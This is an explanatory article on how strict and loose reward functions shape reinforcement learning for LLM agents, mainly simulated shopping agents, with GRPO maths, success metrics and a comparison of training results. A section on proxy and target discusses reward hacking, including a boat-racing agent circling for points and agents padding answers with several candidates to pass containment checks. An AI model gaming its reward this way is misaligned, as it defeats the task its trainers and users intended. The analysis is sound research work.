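# Strict and loose reward functions in reinforcement learning for LLM agents

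## How an agent is trained on a reward, and how its success is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use it as a late stage of training. They also apply it to agents, which are language models that act through tools, for instance by typing queries into a search engine or clicking through web pages, and read the results before acting again.

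Many agent tasks have several requirements, and an agent often meets only some of them. The reward still has to be a single number. A loose reward gives partial credit, usually the average share of requirements met. A strict reward falls sharply, or to zero, when the agent misses any requirement. The choice affects which attempts training makes more common, and experiments comparing the two have had mixed results.

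### A shopping agent

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a rain jacket. The product must meet eight requirements: it must be in the right category (jackets), have four attributes (waterproof, lightweight, hooded, machine-washable), come in two chosen options (blue, size medium) and cost less than 90 dollars.

The example follows the format of two simulated shops. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an imitation shopping site built from 1.18 million Amazon products, with about 12,000 written instructions collected for it. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar site in Chinese, with products from Taobao. It has about 120 very similar items in each of its smallest sub-categories, so an agent can easily find a jacket but may struggle to find the right one.

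At each step of an episode in such a shop, the agent reads the current page, chooses an action, and receives the next page. It might search for "blue waterproof jacket", open the third result, read the description, go back, open another result, select the colour and size, and press the buy button. In WebShop, the agent never sees the list of attributes attached to each product and must infer them from the title and description. The episode ends when the agent buys an item or reaches a step limit, which is 30 actions in the simpler setting of Wang and colleagues. After a purchase, the simulator compares the item with the request and returns one reward between 0 and 1.

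### From the reward to the training update

The policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next move. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent receives zero reward for every intermediate token and the whole reward at the end.

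A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final action. Because the model samples its output at random, it will produce different rollouts for the same jacket request, and training depends on that variation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) train a small question-answering agent that has a Wikipedia search tool. They give each rollout one number and do not score intermediate steps. They also leave the retrieved passages out of the training loss, since the model would otherwise learn to predict text it never wrote. Because each rollout gets only one number, a well-chosen search query and a careless click on the wrong size receive the same score if they occur in the same rollout.

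Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train the model to imitate example responses or rollouts, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT raises the probability of each token in an example given the tokens before it. Someone has to supply good examples for SFT, but reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts.

What connects the score to the model's parameters is the policy gradient:

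$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the attempt scored than a baseline. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes token $a_t$ more likely. Multiplying the gradient by the advantage determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

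The early method REINFORCE uses the raw reward in place of the advantage. The resulting updates are correct on average but very noisy, and when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a bad rollout makes its own tokens more likely, though less so than a good one. Subtracting a baseline from the reward addresses both problems. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy.

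Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the second network. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task, scores them all, and compares each with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. If $A_i$ is positive, the rollout scored above its group's average, and the update makes its tokens more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely, and a rollout with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update.

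If four rollouts for the jacket earn rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two middle rollouts may well have met six of the eight requirements, but the model learns nothing from them because they were average for their group. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward, or halving all four, would leave the advantages unchanged. How generous a reward function is overall therefore makes no difference under GRPO. A strict reward can have an effect only by changing the order of the rollouts within a group or the relative distances between their rewards.

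When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update, however bad the rollouts were. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does in its version of the formula.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose rewards vary little. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and one rollout in eight succeeds. The successful rollout's advantage is then about 2.6, compared with 1.0 for each success in a group where half succeed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias and reports a proposal to drop the division. It also notes that a rare success on a hard task, arguably the most useful rollout in the batch, would then count for less.

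The full GRPO objective also has two terms that limit how far the model changes. One clips the ratio between the new and old probability of what the model wrote, so that a single update gains nothing by moving the ratio past a limit (20% either way in the runs of Jayadas and colleagues). The other penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy. Group sizes vary widely. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs of up to 1,024 tokens per mathematics question, while Jayadas and colleagues used five rollouts per question, with up to ten turns and 8,192 tokens each. Agent rollouts take a lot of compute, which presumably explains much of the difference.

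### Two measures of success

After training, researchers test the agent on a set of tasks and report how well it did. An attribute-level metric is the share of single requirements that the agent met, averaged over tasks. End-to-end success is the share of tasks in which it met every requirement. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, define the pair for written instructions, and the same formulas serve for shopping. With $m$ tasks, $n$ requirements in each, and $s_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the agent met requirement $j$ of task $i$ and 0 if not:

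$$\text{attribute-level} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{end-to-end} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The two metrics differ only in that one uses a sum and the other a product. Harada and colleagues call them instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, and in other benchmarks they are called soft and hard satisfaction rates. In WebShop, the corresponding metrics are the Task Score, which is the average reward times 100, and the Success Rate, which is the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1. The Task Score is only roughly an attribute-level metric, because the score for matching the product type multiplies the rest of the reward. Yao and colleagues' best agent had a Task Score of 62.4 and a Success Rate of 28.7%.

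Measured success also depends on the checker. On prompts with five instructions, Harada and colleagues measured a prompt-level accuracy of 57.4% with rule-based checks and 81.5% with an LLM judge.

The two measures can differ widely when a task has many requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its attribute-level score averages 90%, but its chance of meeting all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For the jacket, which has eight requirements, that chance would be about 43%.

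Because end-to-end success is the product of the ten rates, it can change by a very different amount from the attribute-level score. Raising each rate from 90% to 95% adds five points to the attribute-level score and about 25 points to end-to-end success, which reaches 60%. Raising each from 50% to 60% adds ten points to the attribute-level score and about half a point to end-to-end success, which stays under 1%. A training run on a weak agent can therefore show a steady rise in the attribute-level score and almost no change in completed tasks, even when nothing has gone wrong.

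Independence is assumed for convenience, and the result depends heavily on it. If the agent misses exactly one of the ten requirements on every task, the attribute-level score is 90% and end-to-end success is zero. If it meets every requirement on nine tasks in ten and none on the tenth, both figures are 90%. An attribute-level score of 90% is thus compatible with any end-to-end success rate from 0 to 90%. The rate is higher than the estimate based on independence when misses cluster in the same tasks, and lower when they are spread more evenly across tasks.

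*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing prompts with up to twelve constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid, and checked every constraint by rule. With eight constraints, the models met individual constraints about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found the failures nearly independent, with an average correlation of only 0.067 between pairs of constraints. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%, but the 41% is an average over models of very different strength. The strongest model still met every constraint in at least half of its prompts with six constraints, while 12 of the 15 had fallen below half by three. Each added constraint also lowered the success rate on all the others, to about 92% of its previous level on average, so the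 90% in the example above would probably fall as requirements are added.

When constraints did fail together in Vasileva's data, they depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that involves counting sentences. Similarly, a shopping agent that opens the wrong product page could miss several attributes at once. The correlation between failures also differs between models. Over all prompts, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of single constraints and completed 12.4% of prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro met fewer constraints, 42.1%, but completed 39.4% of prompts. Vasileva attributes such differences to how correlated each model's failures are. Formatting errors may be part of the reason, since failing to put the answer inside the required tags can fail every constraint at once, and the three models that did this most often also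 have the smallest gap between the two measures.

Successes in agent tasks can be more strongly correlated than in writing tasks, because one success may help with the next. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models have to cut the correct wires, teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task needed one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would succeed 31% of the time when it needed five. They succeeded 52% of the time, apparently because a team can reuse the procedure it worked out for the first cut. Each model played only nine episodes per variant, so these figures are rough.

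### Proxy, target and the question to be tested

The target is the behaviour the trainer wants, here choosing a jacket that meets the whole request. The proxy is what the reward measures. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the target. The standard example, which Yang and colleagues repeat, is a boat-racing agent that kept circling a small area to collect the same items instead of finishing the race.

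*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Partial credit can easily produce such a pair. Suppose agent A meets all eight jacket requirements in half of its episodes and four in the other half, while agent B meets seven in every episode. B meets a higher average share of the requirements, 87.5% against 75%, but never buys the right jacket, while A buys it half the time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking when training on the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a base policy had. A reward that rises while end-to-end success stays flat is a milder failure and meets neither definition.

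It is not obvious in advance whether a strict or a loose reward should produce more completed tasks. If misses on different requirements are close to independent, end-to-end success can rise only when the success rates on individual requirements rise, and a loose reward encourages that. But the average of those rates can also rise because the agent gets better at what it already does fairly well. Wang and colleagues found that the agents they tested often satisfied the category and the price cap but failed on attributes and options. If training improves only the first two, the loose reward goes up and the buyer still gets the wrong jacket.

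To isolate the effect of reward strictness, an experiment has to vary the reward and nothing else. Jayadas and colleagues did this with nine runs, testing three reward functions on three random seeds each, with the same model, data, prompt, search tool and optimiser settings. Few comparisons are this well controlled. The question for each is which of the two measures changes, the attribute-level metric or end-to-end success, when only the strictness of the reward changes.

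## How a partly completed task is turned into a score

To design a reward for a task with several requirements, one has to decide how to judge each requirement and how to combine the judgements into one number. Each decision can be strict or loose regardless of the other. For example, a reward can check each requirement leniently but give credit only if every requirement passes, or it can check each one strictly and average the results.

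### Judging a single requirement

Question-answering agents are the simplest case, because they have one main requirement: the answer must be right. Exact match compares the agent's answer $\hat{a}$ with a reference answer $a^*$ after removing capitals, punctuation and articles from both:

$$\text{EM} = \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{norm}(\hat{a}) = \operatorname{norm}(a^*)]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Mary Shelley", the answer "the novelist Mary Shelley" scores 0, even though it is correct.

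Token-F1 gives credit for shared words. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, a method for training search agents, write it as

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot IN}{PN + RN}$$

where $IN$ is the number of words the two answers share, $PN$ the number in the agent's answer and $RN$ the number in the reference. With the article removed, "novelist Mary Shelley" scores 2·2/(3+2) = 0.8. "Percy Shelley" scores 2·1/(2+2) = 0.5, which is half marks for naming the wrong person.

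A containment check asks only whether the reference appears somewhere in the answer:

$$\text{cover} = \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{norm}(a^*) \subseteq \operatorname{norm}(\hat{a})]$$

Containment correctly gives "The novelist Mary Shelley" a score of 1 and "Percy Shelley" a score of 0. But it also gives "Mary Shelley or Jane Austen" a score of 1, whereas token-F1 gives it 0.57. An agent trained on containment could therefore increase its reward by listing several candidates. Song and colleagues use containment only to evaluate their agents, as do Jayadas and colleagues.

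Another option is to have a second language model judge whether the answer is right. Song and colleagues report results for both this check and containment, and neither is consistently more lenient. On the question set HotpotQA, their best agent passed containment on 65.4% of questions and the model judge on 75.0%. On another set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, an older prompting method called IRCoT passed containment on 49.2% and the judge on only 11.4%, perhaps because its answers mentioned the right name without giving it as the final answer.

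A model judge can also give partial marks. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that work with text and images. The right answer is often a list or a description, so a judge scores each final answer anywhere from 0 to 1. Repeated scores for the same answer vary slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would magnify these small differences. The method therefore only subtracts a baseline.

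The simulated shops mostly match strings. Wang and colleagues' ShopSimulator compares attributes and options by fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in wording. If a required attribute is missing from the product's attribute list, the simulator also looks for it in the title and description. This lenient check could presumably credit a jacket described as "not waterproof" when the task asks for a waterproof one. The price check is 1 if the price is within the cap and 0 otherwise.

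The category check is softer. Wang and colleagues give the purchase full marks if it passes any of three tests: its initial search query is identical to the target's, its category path shares at least two nodes with the target's, or more than 20% of the title keywords overlap. Otherwise the score depends on how similar the titles are:

$$r_{\text{cat}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of the three tests is passed} \\ 0.5 & \text{if none is passed} \\ 0.1 & \text{if title similarity is below 0.1} \\ 0 & \text{if title similarity is 0} \end{cases}$$

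A raincoat from a distant branch of the catalogue would score 0.5 if it shared 15% of its title keywords with the target. Wang and colleagues took the rule from WebShop, although the formula in the WebShop paper appears to swap the cases for 0.5 and 1.

Numerical requirements can be scored by how badly the agent misses them. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, do this for writing instructions such as "80 to 120 words". They measure the distance $d$ from the permitted range, divide it by a typical size $s$ for that range, and let the score decay exponentially:

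$$r = \exp(-\alpha\, d/s)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $s = 40$, values chosen here for illustration, a text of 130 words scores 0.78 and one of 200 words scores 0.14. A 0/1 check would fail both. Wen and colleagues designed the rule for instructions that apply to many parts of a text, such as every sentence. Models often fail to follow such instructions perfectly, even after many attempts. They combine the parts' scores with a geometric mean, so one very bad sentence lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average.

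### Combining the judgements

Computed for a single attempt at a task with $n$ requirements, the attribute-level metric and end-to-end success become the average reward and the all-or-nothing reward:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

As before, $s_i$ is 1 if the agent meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that meets six of seven requirements scores 0.857 under the average and 0 under the all-or-nothing reward. Wen and colleagues describe both as common training rewards.

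WebShop uses a version of the average. Let $a$ be the number of requested attributes that the purchased product has, out of $n_a$, and $o$ the number of requested options that match, out of $n_o$. Let $p$ be the 0/1 price check. The reward that Yao and colleagues define is then

$$R_{\text{loose}} = r_{\text{cat}} \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{n_a + n_o + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the price requirement. Even this loose reward is strict about category. The category score multiplies the whole fraction, so an item of a completely unrelated type gets a reward of zero, whatever its colour or price.

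Wang and colleagues compare this reward with one that multiplies the groups together:

$$R_{\text{strict}} = r_{\text{cat}} \cdot \frac{a}{n_a} \cdot \frac{o}{n_o} \cdot p$$

A purchase with the right category and price, three of four attributes and one of two options gets a reward of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Wang and colleagues call this the strict reward, but it still gives partial credit. They rejected a training reward of 1 for a perfect purchase and 0 for anything else because it would make learning in stages difficult. They kept that rule as a separate measure of success.

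Many designs also have a gate, a condition the agent must satisfy before the rest of the score counts. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, train an agent to search the live web with

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{F1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer with a missing tag earns −1, less than a well-formatted answer that is completely wrong. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) applies the same gate to its shopping agent, then scores the ranking of the agent's recommendations. With one target product, that score is $1/\log_2(k+1)$ if the item the user bought is at position $k$ in the top ten, so third place earns 0.5. Song and colleagues instead subtract 2 from the F1 score when the format is wrong. Every badly formatted answer still scores below every well-formatted one, but among badly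 formatted answers, better ones still earn more. *Long-MDR* applies a gate to the agent's behavior, setting the reward to zero if the agent makes more than one tool call in any round.

The gate can also be the correctness of the final answer. *StructReward* (2026) trains models to reason about images in steps, with the reward

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

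Here $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards correct format, $R_{\text{right}}$ a correct final answer, $R_{\text{rule}}$ steps that match a reference solution, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ agreement between the last step and the stated answer. Because $R_{\text{right}}$ multiplies the terms for the steps, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.10 however good its steps were. If each term lies between 0 and 1, a well-formatted correct answer earns between 0.35 and about 1.21.

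A floor guarantees a small payment for good format even when the answer is worthless. One of the three rewards that Jayadas and colleagues compared is

$$R_{\text{floor}} = \begin{cases} \text{F1} & \text{if F1} > 0 \\ 0.1 & \text{if F1} = 0 \text{ and the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A well-formatted answer that shares no word with the reference earns a floor of 0.1. Any other well-formatted answer earns its F1 score without the floor added, so an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.5. A very long answer can therefore earn slightly less with some overlap than with none. For example, a 20-word answer that shares one word with a two-word reference has an F1 of 0.09.

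He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, pay for format and correctness separately. Their agent answers questions with the help of a database of linked facts, and its reward is

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \lambda_{\text{fmt}} R_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda_{\text{acc}} R_{\text{acc}}$$

The reward is a weighted sum of a format term and an answer term, each either 0 or 1. For the smaller of two models, the weights are 0.3 for format and 0.7 for the answer, so a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.3. The format term is the product of four checks, one for each tag the output must contain, so failing any one check makes it 0.

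Some designs give partial credit plus a bonus for getting everything right. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores medical answers against a list of criteria. One of its two rewards rises linearly with partial success and adds a bonus for meeting every criterion. Apart from its penalty for harmful content, this reward has the form $R_{\text{avg}} + b\,R_{\text{all}}$. With $b = 0.5$, meeting six of seven criteria earns 0.857 and meeting all seven earns 1.5.

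Wen and colleagues had a different worry about averages. Once each requirement has a graded score, an agent can collect so many near misses that it outscores one that actually meets more requirements. Their rule therefore counts the requirements fully met, $m$ out of $n$, and adds the average graded score $\bar{g}$ of the ones that failed:

$$R = \frac{m + \bar{g}}{n}$$

Suppose one response meets three of five constraints and scores 0 on the other two, while another meets one constraint and scores 0.9 on each of the other four. A plain average gives the first response 0.6 and the second 0.92. Wen and colleagues' rule gives them 0.6 and 0.38. Because $\bar{g}$, the average score on the missed constraints, is always below 1, meeting one more constraint raises the score more than any improvement on the missed ones.

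### Five purchases under three rules

The jacket request has four attributes, two options and a price cap, so the denominator in the WebShop formula is 7. If five agents each buy a jacket, each gets a category score of 1.

| Purchase | What the agent got | Average | Product | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | One option wrong | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | Two attributes wrong | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0 |
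| D | Over the price cap, otherwise right | 0.857 | 0 | 0 |
| E | One attribute and the price right, nothing else | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |

The average gives B and D the same score because each misses one requirement. The product gives B and C the same score because one has half its options wrong and the other has half its attributes wrong. It also gives D and E the same score, although D is exactly the jacket the buyer described at slightly too high a price and E is hardly the right jacket. The all-or-nothing reward gives all four failures the same score.

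D scores higher than C under the average but lower under the product. If the two were rollouts in the same GRPO group, the choice of rule would determine which one training favoured.

The strict product reward gives partial credit, but most failures may still earn very little. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on single-turn tasks, where the buyer states the whole request at the start. It averaged 63.9% under the loose reward and 44.8% under the strict one, and completed 40.8% of tasks. If each completed task earned full marks under both rewards, the remaining tasks averaged about 39% under the loose reward and only 7% under the strict one, which made the strict reward close to all-or-nothing for this agent.

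### What one more requirement is worth

With the right category, the two graded rewards for the jacket are

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{a + o + p}{7} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{prod}} = \frac{a}{4} \cdot \frac{o}{2} \cdot p$$

Under the average, meeting one more requirement adds 1/7, or about 0.143, to the score, no matter which requirement it is or how many others the agent has met.

Under the product, the gain depends on the other factors:

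$$\Delta_{\text{attribute}} = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{o}{2} \cdot p \qquad \Delta_{\text{option}} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{a}{4} \cdot p \qquad \Delta_{\text{price}} = \frac{a}{4} \cdot \frac{o}{2}$$

Correcting the option in purchase B adds 0.5 to its score. Correcting one attribute in C adds 0.25, and bringing D under the price cap adds 1. In purchase E, where both options are wrong, correcting an attribute adds nothing, while correcting one option adds 0.125. If E were also over the price cap, no single correction would change its score.

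Writing $f_g$ for the share of requirements met in group $g$, the general result is

$$\frac{\partial R_{\text{prod}}}{\partial f_g} = \prod_{h \ne g} f_h = \frac{R_{\text{prod}}}{f_g}$$

where the last step requires $f_g$ to be above zero. For an equal small increase in share, the gain is largest in the group with the smallest share. This is why Wang and colleagues describe the reward as working on a bottleneck principle: improving the weakest factor pays most.

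This result changes slightly, however, because requirements are met in whole units. Meeting one more requirement in a group of $n_g$ raises the group's share by $1/n_g$ and the reward by $R_{\text{prod}}/k_g$, where $k_g$ is the number already met in that group. The gain is therefore largest in the unfinished group with the fewest requirements met. Suppose the agent has two of four attributes, one of two options, and the right price. The attribute and option shares are both 0.5, and the reward is 0.25. Another attribute would raise the reward to 0.375, while the missing option would raise it to 0.5.

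Both rewards run from 0 to 1, so the product gives the same total reward, but more of it comes later, when the other groups already score well. The all-or-nothing reward is the extreme case, giving nothing for the first six requirements and 1 for the seventh.

That does not mean an agent gains nothing by improving one skill under an all-or-nothing reward, because training raises the expected reward over many attempts. Suppose the agent meets requirement $i$ with probability $q_i$, independently of the others. The expected all-or-nothing reward is then the product of the probabilities, and raising one of them pays in proportion to the rest:

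$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}]}{\partial q_i} = \prod_{j \ne i} q_j$$

With seven requirements, raising one success rate by ten percentage points adds about 0.014 to the expected average reward, regardless of the other six rates. The same improvement adds 0.053 to the expected all-or-nothing reward if the other rates are 90%, but only 0.0016 if they are 50%. It adds the same amount to both rewards when the other rates are about 72%. A strict reward therefore gives a good agent a stronger incentive to fix a remaining weakness, but gives a poor agent very little incentive. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so these figures do not directly determine the size of its updates.

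### Choices hidden in the formulas

The average gives more weight to groups of requirements with more items. Attributes make up 4/7 of the jacket's score and the price only 1/7. If the request had listed one attribute instead of four, the price would have counted for 1/4. So how much the price counts depends on how many other requirements the buyer mentioned, or on how many attributes someone divided the description into.

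When group scores are multiplied, a group of any size can reduce the reward to zero, and a single item counts for more in a small group than in a large one. The grouping also determines how strict the reward is. The product would equal the average if all seven requirements formed one group, and the all-or-nothing reward if each formed its own. ShopSimulator lies between the two, with separate factors for attributes, options and price. A request without options would make the option factor 0/0, so an implementation needs a rule for empty groups, presumably to count them as 1.

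Designers can also give parts of the reward explicit weights. He et al. give format a weight of 0.3 for their smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one, because they expected the smaller model to need more help following the required structure. *RealWorldShop* (2026), which trains conversational shopping agents, adds separate terms for the task, for claims supported by the product catalogue, for the buyer's constraints and for correct tool use, then subtracts a penalty for invalid behaviour. A designer who adds such terms must decide how much correct tool use should count relative to finding a suitable product.

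Price shows how judging and combining interact. Both shop rewards judge price as 0 or 1. If the jacket costs 91 dollars against a cap of 90, the average falls by 1/7, while the product falls to 0. A score of 0 may be right for a buyer with exactly 90 dollars, but many buyers would rather pay one dollar more than receive the wrong size. A designer could keep the product and soften the price check, for example by using Wen and colleagues' exponential decay. With the overshoot measured as a fraction of the cap and $\alpha = 5$, the price factor would be 0.76 for a jacket costing 95 dollars and below 0.01 for one costing 180 dollars.

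A reward of zero understates the value of purchase D if the purchase is worth something to the buyer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) call any such mismatch a reward error in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* and argue that scoring mediocre work too low can sometimes speed up learning. A designer may therefore have reason to choose a zero that the buyer would consider unfair.

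## Shopping agents trained with a loose and with a strict reward

The most direct comparison of the two rewards for shopping agents comes from Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, who developed ShopSimulator. They trained the same model separately with the loose average and the strict product in four versions of the shopping task, and concluded that the strict reward was better in all four. Their results mostly support this, but the gains are modest, one version shows no gain in completed tasks, and they report only one run for each condition.

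### The shop and its shoppers

The team built the shop from a June 2025 snapshot of Taobao. The full catalogue has 1.34 million products, but searching it was slow and expensive, so all the experiments use a subset of 20,000 or 24,000 (the paper gives both figures). The team dropped simple product categories and kept popular, very similar items from the rest.

Each task has exactly one correct product. Annotators used its title, attributes, options and price to write a request for it, without copying the title or the main keywords. They checked that no similar product met the whole request. In one example, the buyer wants genuine, unisex, cushioned, wear-resistant badminton shoes with a wide fit, in blue and white, size 40, for at most 550 yuan.

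In the single-turn scenario, the agent reads the whole request at the start. In the multi-turn scenario, a large language model plays the shopper and is instructed to open with a vague wish, wait for the agent to ask about details, and refuse any purchase until the agent has heard all of them. Each scenario also has a personalised version, in which some requirements appear only in a profile of the shopper, which lists details such as shoe size, favourite brands and recent searches. A language model drafted the profiles and annotators revised them. The test set has 1,459 ordinary tasks and 1,343 personalised ones.

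### Partial and full success before training

Wang and colleagues first tested 14 existing models. Averaged over the four scenarios, GPT-5 had a loose score of 59.5, a strict score of 36.6 and a full success rate of 32.7%, the highest of any model. Claude 4 Sonnet had a higher loose score, 61.5, but a slightly lower full success rate, 31.5%. The gap between loose score and success rate was proportionally wider for weak models. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had a loose score of 41.2 and completed 12.9% of tasks.

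At least one of the figures reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro must be wrong. It has a multi-turn success rate of 29.1% and a strict score of 23.8, but the strict score can't be lower than the success rate, because every fully successful purchase earns full marks on it.

These models are from 2025. Newer ones complete more tasks on newer benchmarks, but the gap between partial and full success remains. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) has 291 tasks in which an agent fills a basket within a budget and applies coupons. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.8 passed each of seven criteria on 71% to 100% of tasks, but passed all seven on only 49.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar spread and passed all seven on 50.2%. One weak criterion can account for most of the failures. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 passed six of the criteria on at least 76% of tasks, but met all the presentation requirements, the seventh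 criterion, on only 19.6%. Its overall success rate was 11.3%.

The two measures can also rank newer models differently. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 met more of the individual requirements than Claude Opus 4.6 (81.0% against 76.6%) but got fewer tasks right (47.0% against 57.1%). Opus finished 84.6% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 finished 99.4%, so unfinished tasks probably lowered Opus's score on individual requirements.

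### One model, two rewards

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using a separate run for each combination of scenario and reward. Each run had 200 updates, and for each update the model attempted 32 tasks eight times each, for a total of 51,200 rollouts. The team left out GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, to encourage exploration. Each run drew 6,400 tasks, which is less than a third of the 21,962 ordinary training tasks but nearly twice the 3,383 personalised ones, so the personalised runs must have repeated many tasks.

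The table gives test results in percent. "Purchases" is the share of episodes in which the agent bought anything at all.

| Scenario | Training reward | Loose score | Full success | Attributes | Options | Price | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Loose | 59.34 | 28.07 | 60.50 | 36.35 | 82.80 | 91.59 |
| | Strict | 62.52 | 30.19 | 63.96 | 38.39 | 85.50 | 94.10 |
| Multi-turn | Loose | 49.55 | 18.64 | 50.25 | 22.16 | 80.60 | 92.60 |
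| | Strict | 53.89 | 22.32 | 54.61 | 25.67 | 86.29 | 97.46 |
| Single-turn, personalised | Loose | 66.91 | 32.98 | 69.48 | 42.22 | 88.32 | 99.77 |
| | Strict | 69.07 | 38.37 | 71.87 | 47.07 | 87.06 | 97.29 |
| Multi-turn, personalised | Loose | 63.20 | 28.44 | 67.00 | 36.11 | 82.73 | 99.85 |
| | Strict | 64.01 | 28.29 | 67.62 | 36.30 | 83.99 | 99.78 |

Both rewards substantially improved task completion. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 14.1% of single-turn tasks and 6.5% of multi-turn tasks. Training with the loose reward alone roughly doubled the single-turn rate and nearly tripled the multi-turn rate.

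The strict-trained agents had higher full-success rates in three of the four scenarios, by 2.1, 3.7 and 5.4 percentage points. In the multi-turn personalised scenario, the loose-trained agent was ahead by 0.15 points, or about two tasks in 1,343. The claim that strict training does better in every scenario therefore holds for the two graded scores, the loose and strict averages, but not for full success.

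Some of these differences could be due to chance. If we treat the two runs in each pair as independent samples, the 95% margin of error from the choice of test tasks alone is about 3 to 3.5 points. The single-turn difference of 2.1 points is within this margin, but the multi-turn and single-turn personalised differences are larger. The true margins are probably a little narrower, because both agents were tested on the same tasks. However, these margins don't account for randomness in training. Two runs with the same reward can end several points apart, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars. They also plot success during training, but on a random sample of 128 test tasks, which gives each run a margin of about 8 points.

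The table above omits the category column, which matches the purchases column to two decimal places in every run. If that isn't a copying error, every purchase earned full marks for category, including those made by the untrained model. The generous category check would then have had no influence on training, and the comparison would depend only on attributes, options and price.

### Why did strict training raise the loose score too?

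Oddly, the agents trained on the loose score scored lower on it than the agents trained on the strict reward. An agent that maximised the loose score perfectly could not score lower on it than any other agent, so either the loose-trained agents had not learned all they could or the result was due to chance. The strict reward may have sped up learning within the 200 updates, for example by spreading the rewards of the eight rollouts in a group further apart, but the published results don't show this.

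In the two non-personalised scenarios, the strict-trained agents scored higher partly because they made more purchases, and an episode without a purchase earns nothing. The extra purchases account for about half of their lead on the loose score in the single-turn scenario and about 60% in the multi-turn one.

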